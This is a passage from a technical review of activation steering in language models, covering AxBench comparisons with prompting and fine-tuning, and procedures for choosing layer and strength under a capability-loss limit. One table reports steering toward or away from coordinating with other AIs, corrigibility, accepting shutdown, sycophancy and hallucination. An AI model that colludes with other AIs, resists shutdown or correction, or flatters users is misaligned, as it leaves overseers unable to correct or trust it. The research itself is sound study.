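Suppose a steering vector is the sum of two perpendicular components, each of length 1. The first adds 1 point of behaviour per unit of strength and has a damage curvature of 1. The second adds only 0.2 points and has a curvature of 9. At a strength of α, the full vector adds 1.2α points of behaviour and does ½ × (1 + 9) × α², or 5α², of damage. Without the second component, the vector adds α points and does 0.5α² of damage. To gain 1.2 points, the full vector needs a strength of 1 and does 5 units of damage, while the trimmed vector needs a strength of 1.2 and does only 0.72. Trimming reduces the damage for any given gain in behaviour here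 because the more damaging component adds so little to the behaviour. If that component produced most of the behaviour, removing it would make steering worse.

An experiment by Aparin and Gaintseva supports the idea that equally large changes can do very different amounts of damage. They took activations already steered to the target cosine and turned the part perpendicular to the steering vector by a further 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which left the activation's length and its cosine with the steering vector unchanged. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when they turned this part toward random directions, and by 32% to 43% when they turned it toward the directions in which activations vary most. Each range comes from only two test cases, so the exact sizes are uncertain. The pattern fits the results for CCS, which also removes parts of a vector and kept long conversations more fluent than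 CAA did.

A better direction can also be combined with a gate, which is a rule for when to use it. In the toxicity tests by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, the trained LinEAS method left less toxicity than CAA in one of the three models when neither method had a gate, and in two of the three when both did.

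## How does steering compare with prompting and fine-tuning?

When a user can describe the target in words, a good prompt usually gives more control than a steering vector and degrades the text less. Steering can do better on broad traits such as emotions, and in small models that follow instructions poorly. Combining the two often gives the most control.

Steering can make a model's output less fluent, which is worth accepting only if simpler methods cannot give the same control. A prompt takes minutes to write and needs no access to the model's activations. Macocco and colleagues found that prompting beat steering at adding a concept but not at removing toxicity, while Auto Steer reduced accuracy far more than prompts did.

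### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that many later studies use. They tested Gemma 2 2B at layers 10 and 20 of 26, and Gemma 2 9B at layers 20 and 31 of 42. For each of the four settings, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, such as "biographical information about a person". GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training answers containing each concept, and the model to be steered wrote 72 ordinary answers.

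The steered models answered ten general instructions per concept at each of 14 strengths. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria, which were presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The researchers used five of the instructions to choose a strength for each concept and reported the score on the other five. For the prompting baseline, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept, and the researchers placed it before the instruction.

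The overall score, like Louapre's, is the harmonic mean of the three ratings a, b and c: 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or zero if any rating is zero. An invented example shows how this scoring affects the choice of strength.

| Strength | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Strong | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
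| Very strong | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The very strong setting gets full marks for the concept but zero overall because the text is unreadable, whereas a plain average would give it half marks.

The next table gives the main results. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT trains a small change to the activations. The results for full fine-tuning cover only 20 concepts.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
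|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Difference of means | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE feature | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Any answer with no zero among its three ratings scored at least 1, so an average of 0.32 means that at most 32% of the answers had no zeros. With prompting in the larger model, more than half of the answers had no zeros.

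The gap between prompting and the simple vectors is too wide for a few bad settings to explain, but the design does put steering at some disadvantage. Each strength was chosen using only five instructions, so a single answer could change the average by up to 0.4, which is more than the difference of means scored. Some of the chosen strengths were therefore probably poor, while prompting needed none. Steering also scored lower at the later layers, as earlier sweeps across layers would suggest.

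*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that AxBench's concepts are often very narrow and that its instructions were not designed to test those concepts. A good score on a concept like "layout attributes in a UI design context" is weak evidence of control over honesty or tone. LoReFT also makes the line between steering and fine-tuning less clear, since Wu and colleagues count it as fine-tuning although it changes activations, as steering does.

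### Did AxBench underrate sparse autoencoders?

In their May 2026 reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAE features scored poorly largely because their labels, which an automated pipeline had written, were bad. They instead labelled features with Stack Exchange tags, kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum, and steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32. On several forums, the features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but below prompting.

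Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a strength for each feature, and say that AxBench used one strength for all of them. According to Wu and colleagues, however, AxBench already chose a strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen searched more carefully, using about 15 instructions to choose among 20 strengths, so better selection may account for some of the gain, though probably not much. When they tested 100 random features with the old labels, the scores were about as low as in AxBench. If they chose those strengths in the same way, most of the improvement must have come from the features and labels.

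Easier concepts probably also helped raise the SAE features' scores. Prompting scores rose too with the new labels, which are plain topics such as "baseball". The LoRA scores come from AxBench's harder concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen did not retrain LoRA on the new concepts, where it might also have improved, and this weakens the claim that SAE features match LoRA.

The better evidence is that the features came close to prompting on the concept rating, which used the same labels for both methods. The features can clearly produce their topics, so most of the remaining gap must lie in relevance and fluency. For example, when asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model steered with a "China" feature recommended the Forbidden City. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept and 0 for relevance, so the overall score was 0.

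The judge also made mistakes that lowered steering's scores. When steered with an ornithology feature, the model described Walt Disney as a bird that grew up among finches and sparrows, and the judge gave the response 0 for the concept.

Results from the best-matched features show that some features steer well, but a user who wants a particular concept may not find a good feature for it. The method also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and see more use for it in research than in products.

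### Newer steering methods

Better vectors have narrowed the gap on AxBench and reversed it on some other tasks. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* compares prompting with CAA and with its own method, CCS. The results below are for Gemma 2 9B, with AxBench scored from 0 to 2 and the other tasks from 0 to 100.

| Target | Unsteered | Prompting | CAA | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
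| AxBench concepts | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Truthful and informative answers | 79.5 | 71.9 | 84.8 | 92.2 |
| Personality traits | 60.7 | 70.4 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| Emotions | 23.2 | 76.7 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

Prompting did best only on AxBench, where the answer has to contain specific content. The personality and emotion scores include only settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85%, so steering's lead there did not come from settings that badly degraded the text. In a human study, 23 raters ranked the methods on AxBench in the same order as the judge did.

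The prompting baseline was weak, though. The researchers tuned the steering strength for each concept but prompted with one short instruction, along the lines of "focus on incorporating" the concept. In Gemma, prompting made answers less truthful or less informative than no prompt. Plain CAA did not beat prompting on personality or emotion in the other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

*Steer Like the LLM* observes that a prompt also works by changing activations. The researchers have the model write an answer with a steering prompt, then run the same answer through the model without the prompt. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first shows how the prompt changed the activations at each token. The change was large at some tokens and barely present at others, whereas a fixed steering vector changes the activations equally at every token.

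Their method, PSR, imitates this pattern:

h′ = h + α × max(0, w · h + b) × z

PSR pushes activations along a steering direction z, and training sets w and b so that the push depends on the token's activation h. If w · h + b is 3 at one token and −1 at another, PSR pushes the first by 3αz and leaves the second alone. PSR compares favourably with prompting on AxBench and on persona steering. It can in principle surpass the prompts it imitates, because researchers can discard the answers in which prompting failed.

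Trained steering can also come close to LoRA. On 500 AxBench concepts in Gemma 2 2B, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.867 for a "shift adapter", which learns a shift to the activations, and 0.914 for LoRA. Both are well above the 0.64 that LoRA scored in the original benchmark. Training choices evidently matter a lot, so ranking methods by scores from different papers is unsafe.

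### Control and quality in summaries

Summaries are a useful test because a reader can check them against the source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used difference-of-means vectors for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability to steer 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. When prompting, they added a phrase such as "using simple and easy to understand language" to the request.

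The table shows the results of steering toward simpler language (positive strengths) or more complex language (negative strengths). GPT-5-mini rated 250 summaries on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
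| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

A strength of 0.5 produced all the available simplicity at almost no cost. Going to 2 gained nothing and halved the fluency.

The models began to invent facts that suited the steering before their text became repetitive. One article described criticism of Finnair over its statements about flying in Ukrainian airspace, but Llama 3.2 1B, steered toward positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, wrote that the airline "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". This error is more dangerous than a repetitive loop because the sentence is fluent.

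Braun and colleagues conclude that steering gives stronger control than prompting in small models and about equal control in large ones. In Llama 3.2 1B, a prompt for positive sentiment raised the average sentiment score from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering beat the prompt only at the higher of two strengths, raising the score to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. Prompting barely affected quality, whereas steering for sentiment lowered the quality of summaries at strengths above 1.5 in the larger Llama 3.1 8B, and smaller models were generally less robust.

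Combining prompting with steering worked better than either method alone. In Gemma 3 12B, a prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 shifted sentiment about as much as steering alone did at 1.5. Adding the prompt somewhat lowered quality at any given strength, but the same effect required much less strength. Very strong steering still ruined the summaries.

### Do the effects of a prompt and a vector add up?

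Panickssery and colleagues tested the same combination in Llama 2 13B Chat, using system prompts that told the model to show each behaviour. The table gives their multiple-choice scores, with a steering multiplier of +1. The last column is calculated from the other scores, assuming that the two effects add in log-odds. The paper labels "accepting shutdown" as survival instinct, but its system prompts and rating scale treat acceptance as the positive direction.

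| Behaviour | Neither | Steering | Prompt | Both | Both, if effects add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Myopia | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Accepting shutdown | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
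| Refusal | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

For corrigibility, the unsteered log-odds are log(0.57/0.43), or 0.28. Steering adds 1.30 and the prompt adds 1.04, which gives 2.63, or a probability of 0.93. The score with both steering and the prompt is also 0.93, and the calculation is within about 0.05 of the combined score for every behaviour except hallucination. This is only a rough check, because the scores are averages over questions, but it fits Bigelow and colleagues' finding that examples in the prompt and steering have additive effects.

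Combining the prompt with the steering vector scored highest on five of the seven behaviours. On sycophancy and refusal, the prompt alone did best, and adding the vector lowered the score. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that better prompts might have closed some of the gap.

### Fine-tuning on the same examples

The same team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the questions used to build the vectors. Fine-tuning had a larger effect than steering for six of the seven behaviours on multiple-choice tests and for five on free-form answers. The free-form score for corrigibility, for example, rose from 2.8 out of 10 to 4.7 with steering, 6.5 with fine-tuning and 7.3 with both. Adding steering to the fine-tuned model improved only three of the seven free-form scores.

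Fine-tuning failed most clearly on sycophancy, where it lowered the free-form score from 0.58 to zero, while steering raised it to 1.26. The paper attributes this to poor generalisation from multiple-choice questions to free text. But the fine-tuned model chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the multiple-choice test questions, so it had not learned the behaviour in that format either. The researchers did not tune the training settings, and fine-tuning might have succeeded with better ones.

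Fine-tuning took about ten minutes on two GPUs, while building a vector took less than five minutes on one. The difference is small for a single behaviour, but it matters more to someone who wants to try hundreds of behaviours or switch them on and off between requests.

### Where steering still has an advantage

Steering is most useful when prompts give poor control. A user can raise the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6, but can't ask for slightly more cheerfulness as precisely in a prompt. Bao and colleagues found that steering can also work against the prompt. They used the system prompt to instruct Llama 2 13B Chat to show the opposite of the target behaviour, and steering still raised the score for six of the seven behaviours. The hallucination score, for instance, rose from 0.47 to 0.68 despite an instruction to be accurate. This could help a developer whose model receives hostile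 instructions, as long as only the developer controls the activations.

Researchers also use steering to learn what a direction does inside the network. If strengthening the direction makes a model write about dinosaurs, that is causal evidence about its role. A prompt about dinosaurs would produce the same text without testing the direction.

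## How should layer and strength be chosen under a limit on capability loss?

One approach is to set the largest acceptable loss of capability in advance, choose the setting that changes behaviour most without exceeding that limit, and test it on new questions. Raj did this for CAA in November 2026. With a limit of 3 percentage points, nearly three-quarters of the chosen settings passed the final test. But the limit applied to only three benchmarks, and the same settings made the models worse at school maths, which was not one of them.

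### Raj's procedure

Raj steered four models toward and away from seven behaviours, which gives 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. For each combination, he followed the same steps:

1. Build a vector at every layer from one set of question pairs. Rescale the seven vectors at each layer to the same length, so that a coefficient gives the same push for every behaviour.
2. Choose the layer by its effect on behaviour alone, using a second set of questions.
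3. At that layer, test nine coefficients from −2 to 2, in steps of 0.5, on the behaviour and on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag.
4. Discard every coefficient that may have lowered accuracy on any of the three benchmarks by more than the limit.
5. From the coefficients that remain, take the one with the largest gain in the intended direction. If none of them helps, leave the model unsteered.
6. Freeze the layer and coefficient, then test them on a third set of behaviour questions and a new set of benchmark questions.

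Step 4 includes the words "may have" because Raj compares the limit with the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy, not with the measured loss. To calculate the interval, he resamples the benchmark questions 10,000 times and recalculates the change each time. A coefficient passes only if the lower bound is within the limit on all three benchmarks.

The table illustrates this for one direction with invented numbers. The last two columns are in percentage points and refer to the benchmark with the lowest bound.

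| Coefficient | Gain in behaviour | Measured change in accuracy | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.13 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −2.9 | −4.7 |

With a 1-point limit, the procedure selects a coefficient of 0.5. It rejects a coefficient of 1, even though the measured loss is only 0.7 points, because the true loss could be as large as 1.9 points. With a 3-point limit, it selects 1.5. It still selects 1.5 with a 5-point limit, because a coefficient of 2 has a smaller effect on behaviour than 1.5 does.

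### One case: hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B

For hallucination, Raj built the vectors from 900 question pairs and used 300 other questions to choose the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chosen layer was 13 (fractional depth 0.42). Raj then tested each coefficient on 4,418 benchmark questions. In this model, the benchmark closest to the limit on capability loss was often MMLU.

Raj tested the settings he had selected under the 3-point limit on 150 two-option TruthfulQA questions that he had not used for the selection. Steering toward hallucination raised the average probability of the false answer by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.056), and steering away from it lowered that probability by 0.042 (0.022 to 0.062). Both effects are small but clear, and in the intended direction.

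The setting that had met a strict test on three benchmarks did less well on free text. Raj gave the model 24 open-ended prompts. With steering toward hallucination, five of the answers had still not ended after 4,096 tokens. In an example that Raj picked for its contrast, he asked which Western countries have shorter paid vacations than the United States. The steered model named the UK, Australia and New Zealand, which all have longer ones.

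### Did the settings hold up on new questions?

The effects on behaviour did carry over to new questions. Raj selected 109 different nonzero settings across the three limits. Their average gain was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on the new ones, and the two sets of gains had a rank correlation of 0.945. For a single setting, the two gains differed by 0.019 on average. Picking the best of several options usually exaggerates the result, but the exaggeration was negligible here, probably because Raj compared few coefficients on a fairly large number of questions.

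Capability was harder to preserve. A setting passed the final test if its gain in behaviour was clearly above zero and its lower bounds for capability on the new benchmark questions were again within the limit.

| Limit | Nonzero settings chosen | Passed both tests | Share of nonzero settings | Share of all 56 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
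| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Raj calculates the shares from nonzero settings only, which makes the 1-point limit look better than it was. The procedure left the model unsteered in 32 of the 56 combinations, so the user got a confirmed result in only 16% of all combinations. The smallest coefficient tested was 0.5, and a finer grid might have found weaker settings that passed.

With a 1-point limit on capability loss, 23 of the 24 nonzero settings kept their effect on behaviour, but only nine met the limit. With a 3-point limit, 48 of 55 kept their effect and 44 met the limit. At that limit, 12 of 14 settings passed both tests in Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 8 of 14 in Mistral 7B.

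Many of the failures at 1 point may be statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose that on 1,500 questions, steering makes 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, leaving accuracy unchanged. The standard error of the change is √(60)/1,500, or about 0.5 points, so the lower bound is about −1.0 and a harmless setting is on the edge of failing. With 6,000 questions and the same proportions, the bound would be about −0.5 and the setting would pass.

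The procedure also favours strong settings, which tend to lie close to the limit. A setting that only just passes on one set of questions can easily fail on another, even if its true effect on capability is the same. A failure therefore means only that Raj could not rule out a loss above the limit. Enforcing a 1-point limit requires several thousand questions per benchmark.

### Would any push of the same size have worked?

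Steering in a random direction can also change a model's answers by disrupting it. To check that the CAA directions mattered, Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control direction, using 20 of each. The first kind were random directions of the same length as the CAA vector. The second kind came from the same examples as the CAA vector, but with the positive and negative labels swapped at random in about half of the pairs. The third kind were random directions whose strength he adjusted until they changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vector did. He measured that change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

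The average gain was 0.124 with CAA and below 0.004 with every kind of control. This difference overstates the evidence for CAA, because a random direction is as likely to raise the behaviour as to lower it, so the average would be near zero even if every random direction had a large effect. A better test is how often CAA beat the 97.5th percentile of the 20 controls, which is Raj's measure. It did so in about 96% of settings against random directions of equal length, 84% against those matched by KL divergence, and 72.5% against the directions with swapped labels.

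CAA may have done worst against the swapped labels because many directions computed from swapped labels still resemble the real one. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined 320 such directions for a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3 14B. A quarter of them had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and directions more similar to it tended to have larger effects on behaviour (rank correlation 0.94). Only four had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four had cosine similarities above 0.8.

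The reason is that swapping labels reverses each pair's difference but leaves it on the same line. If each difference has a large component along the average direction, a random mixture of pluses and minuses seldom cancels it completely, and rescaling the result to full length magnifies what is left. The typical size of the cosine, in either direction, is roughly

A = (typical component of a difference along the average) / (typical length of a difference)

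With differences of length 5 and components of length 3, A is 0.6, close to the 0.61 in the Qwen3 experiment. Using more pairs does not reduce A. A vector that does no better than such controls may therefore still be specific to the behaviour. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines alongside the comparison, which requires no extra model runs.

### What the limit did not protect

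Raj also tested the settings chosen under the 3-point limit on tasks he had not used to select them. Accuracy on GSM8K's maths word problems fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%.

The GSM8K figure is imprecise because Raj used only 64 questions, so each one is worth 1.6 percentage points. The loss was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases and inconclusive in the rest, but chance alone would produce only one or two clear losses. Stronger steering also tended to do more harm. The rank correlation between relative strength η and the loss was 0.57 for GSM8K and 0.82 for the log of perplexity.

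A model can easily stay within 3 points on the protected benchmarks and still lose 10 points on GSM8K, because all three protected benchmarks are multiple choice. As the earlier MMLU results showed, multiple-choice tests can miss damage that builds up over a long written answer. Adding GSM8K to the protected set would be the obvious improvement, though it would take much more compute.

Free-text answers also showed that steering sometimes failed to control the target behaviour. A judge model rated the answers for that behaviour from 0 to 4, and the scores here are averages over the four models.

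| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered toward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy rose when Raj steered toward it and fell when he steered away from it. Refusal also fell when he steered away from it, but did not rise when he steered toward it. Hallucination rose slightly in both directions, perhaps because any steering strong enough to have an effect makes the model less accurate.

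These averages leave out the worst answers. Raj removed 12 of the 288 prompts because at least one of the three answers never ended. All 12 involved Llama 3.1. Five were the hallucination prompts described above, and in the other seven he had steered away from refusal. Excluding them keeps the comparison between conditions fair, but a user would count an endless answer as a failure, so the share of such answers should be reported with the scores.

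Changing the subject of the questions also weakened the effect. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about language research and tested them on political questions, then did the reverse. In the nine cases with a clear effect on the original subject, the median effect on the new one was 46.5% as large. But in one Mistral case, steering that reduced sycophancy about research slightly increased it about politics, and some effects in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 more than doubled.

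Steering can also do more damage on prompts unlike those used to choose the strength. Yang and colleagues chose strengths with English prompts and then tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The target concept often remained as strong as in English, but fluency and relevance fell further. Capability loss therefore needs to be checked against the limit on the kind of prompts the model will receive.

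### Choosing the layer and strength together

Raj fixed the layer before considering capability. Suppose layer 13 can raise a behaviour by up to 0.30, but by only 0.12 within the limit on capability loss, while layer 11 can raise it by up to 0.25, and by 0.20 within the limit. Using this procedure, Raj would choose layer 13 without finding out that layer 11 has the larger effect within the limit.

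It is common to choose the layer before the strength. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers vision-language models to respond to ambiguous questions, selects layers using coefficients of +1 and −1, then tunes the strength. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) picks the layer with the widest range of effects, then searches more finely over strength. It discards any setting at which the model completes fewer than 80% of its tasks. This limit is simple to apply but much looser than Raj's.

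There is good evidence that the order in which layer and strength are chosen matters. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched layers and coefficients together for 20 concepts in models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Some concepts could be steered well across a wide range of nearby settings. Others had a narrow peak, where a small change in the layer or coefficient sharply reduced the score. A search that fixes either the layer or the coefficient first can miss such a peak.

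The difficulty is the amount of computation. For one behaviour at one layer, Raj's procedure tests each of eight nonzero coefficients on 4,418 benchmark questions, which makes about 35,000 evaluations. Repeating this at all nine layers he considered closely would take about 318,000. Two studies suggest how to shorten the list of layers.

Robertson and colleagues rank the layers by how well the differences between positive and negative examples agree in direction at the last token of the prompt. They then search only the top 15, using an algorithm that picks each new setting based on the results so far. With this method, getting within 5% of the best score found took an average of 8.2 trials instead of 13.7, and the final score hardly changed. The method noticeably hurt results in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, and the largest loss was 10.8 points out of 100.

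*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) ranks layers by d′, the measure of how well a vector separates its own training examples. The full search tested five coefficients at each of 22 layers, which took 110 runs for each behaviour. Testing only the three layers with the highest d′ took 15 runs and achieved a median of 97% of the improvement from the full search, compared with 83% for the top layer alone. For free text, the median for the three layers was between 90% and 100%, depending on which tokens the vectors came from.

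The shortcut worked least well for hallucination. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised the score from 0.36 to 0.80 at the best layer, but only to 0.66 with the three-layer shortlist and to 0.48 with the top layer. Each score comes from 50 test questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

A reasonable compromise is to shortlist three layers in this way and run the capability tests at each. With Raj's benchmarks and coefficients, that would take about 106,000 questions, a third as many as testing nine layers would take. No study has compared this with Raj's procedure. It is also unclear how his results would change in larger models, since all four models he tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

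### A two-step rule for strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proposes a simpler rule for a layer that the user has already chosen:

1. Find the largest strength at which the model still works properly. Signs that the push is too strong are that a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or that the output no longer depends on the prompt.
2. Below that strength, choose the value that expresses the concept most while keeping the rise in cross-entropy under a set threshold.

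The paper derives this rule from its theory but does not test it against other ways of choosing a strength. The rule's second step has the same form as Raj's, with cross-entropy in place of benchmark accuracy. Cross-entropy is more precise because it changes with every small shift in probability at every token, whereas a benchmark answer is scored only as right or wrong. A few hundred passages can therefore reveal a loss that would take thousands of benchmark questions to detect. But a user can't easily tell what a rise of 0.05 in cross-entropy means for the tasks they care about.

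The theory can also shorten the second step. Damage from a small push grows with the square of the strength, so one or two measurements at low strength can be used to estimate roughly what strength would reach the damage threshold. Doubling the threshold allows only about 41% more strength. The estimate becomes unreliable at higher strengths, so the chosen value still needs a direct test.

The first step fills a gap in Raj's procedure. He looked at written answers only after he had frozen the settings, too late to reject the ones that made Llama 3.1 run on without end. Generating a few dozen long answers at each strength, and discarding any strength at which some of them loop or fail to stop, would probably have caught the problem. The two approaches combine well, with written answers checked first and a capability limit then applied to the strengths that remain.

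### What a report of a steering result should state

A reader can reproduce a steering result, and compare it with others, only if the report gives enough detail about the setting and how the researchers found it. It should state:

- **The intervention:** the model, the examples behind the vector, and the layer, component and tokens that receive it. The coefficient should come with the relative strength η.
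- **The search:** how many layers and strengths the researchers tried, and on which questions. If they chose the strength on the same data that they report, as Yang and colleagues did for part of their study, the result may be too favourable.
- **The whole curve:** the change in behaviour and the loss of capability at every strength tested, since a single setting can't show whether a weaker push would have been nearly as effective.
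- **The capability limit:** its size, the tests it covers, the number of questions in each, and whether it applies to the measured loss or to a confidence bound. Results on at least one task outside the limit should accompany it, preferably one with long written answers.
- **Free text:** scores for the behaviour and for fluency, with the share of answers that looped or never ended.
- **Controls:** the full range of effects from random directions, not just their average, and the cosines between the real vector and any controls built from the same examples.
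- **A prompt:** the same measurements for a model that receives a well-written instruction instead of a vector. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, no steering method expressed the concept more strongly than their best prompting method without also causing more side effects.
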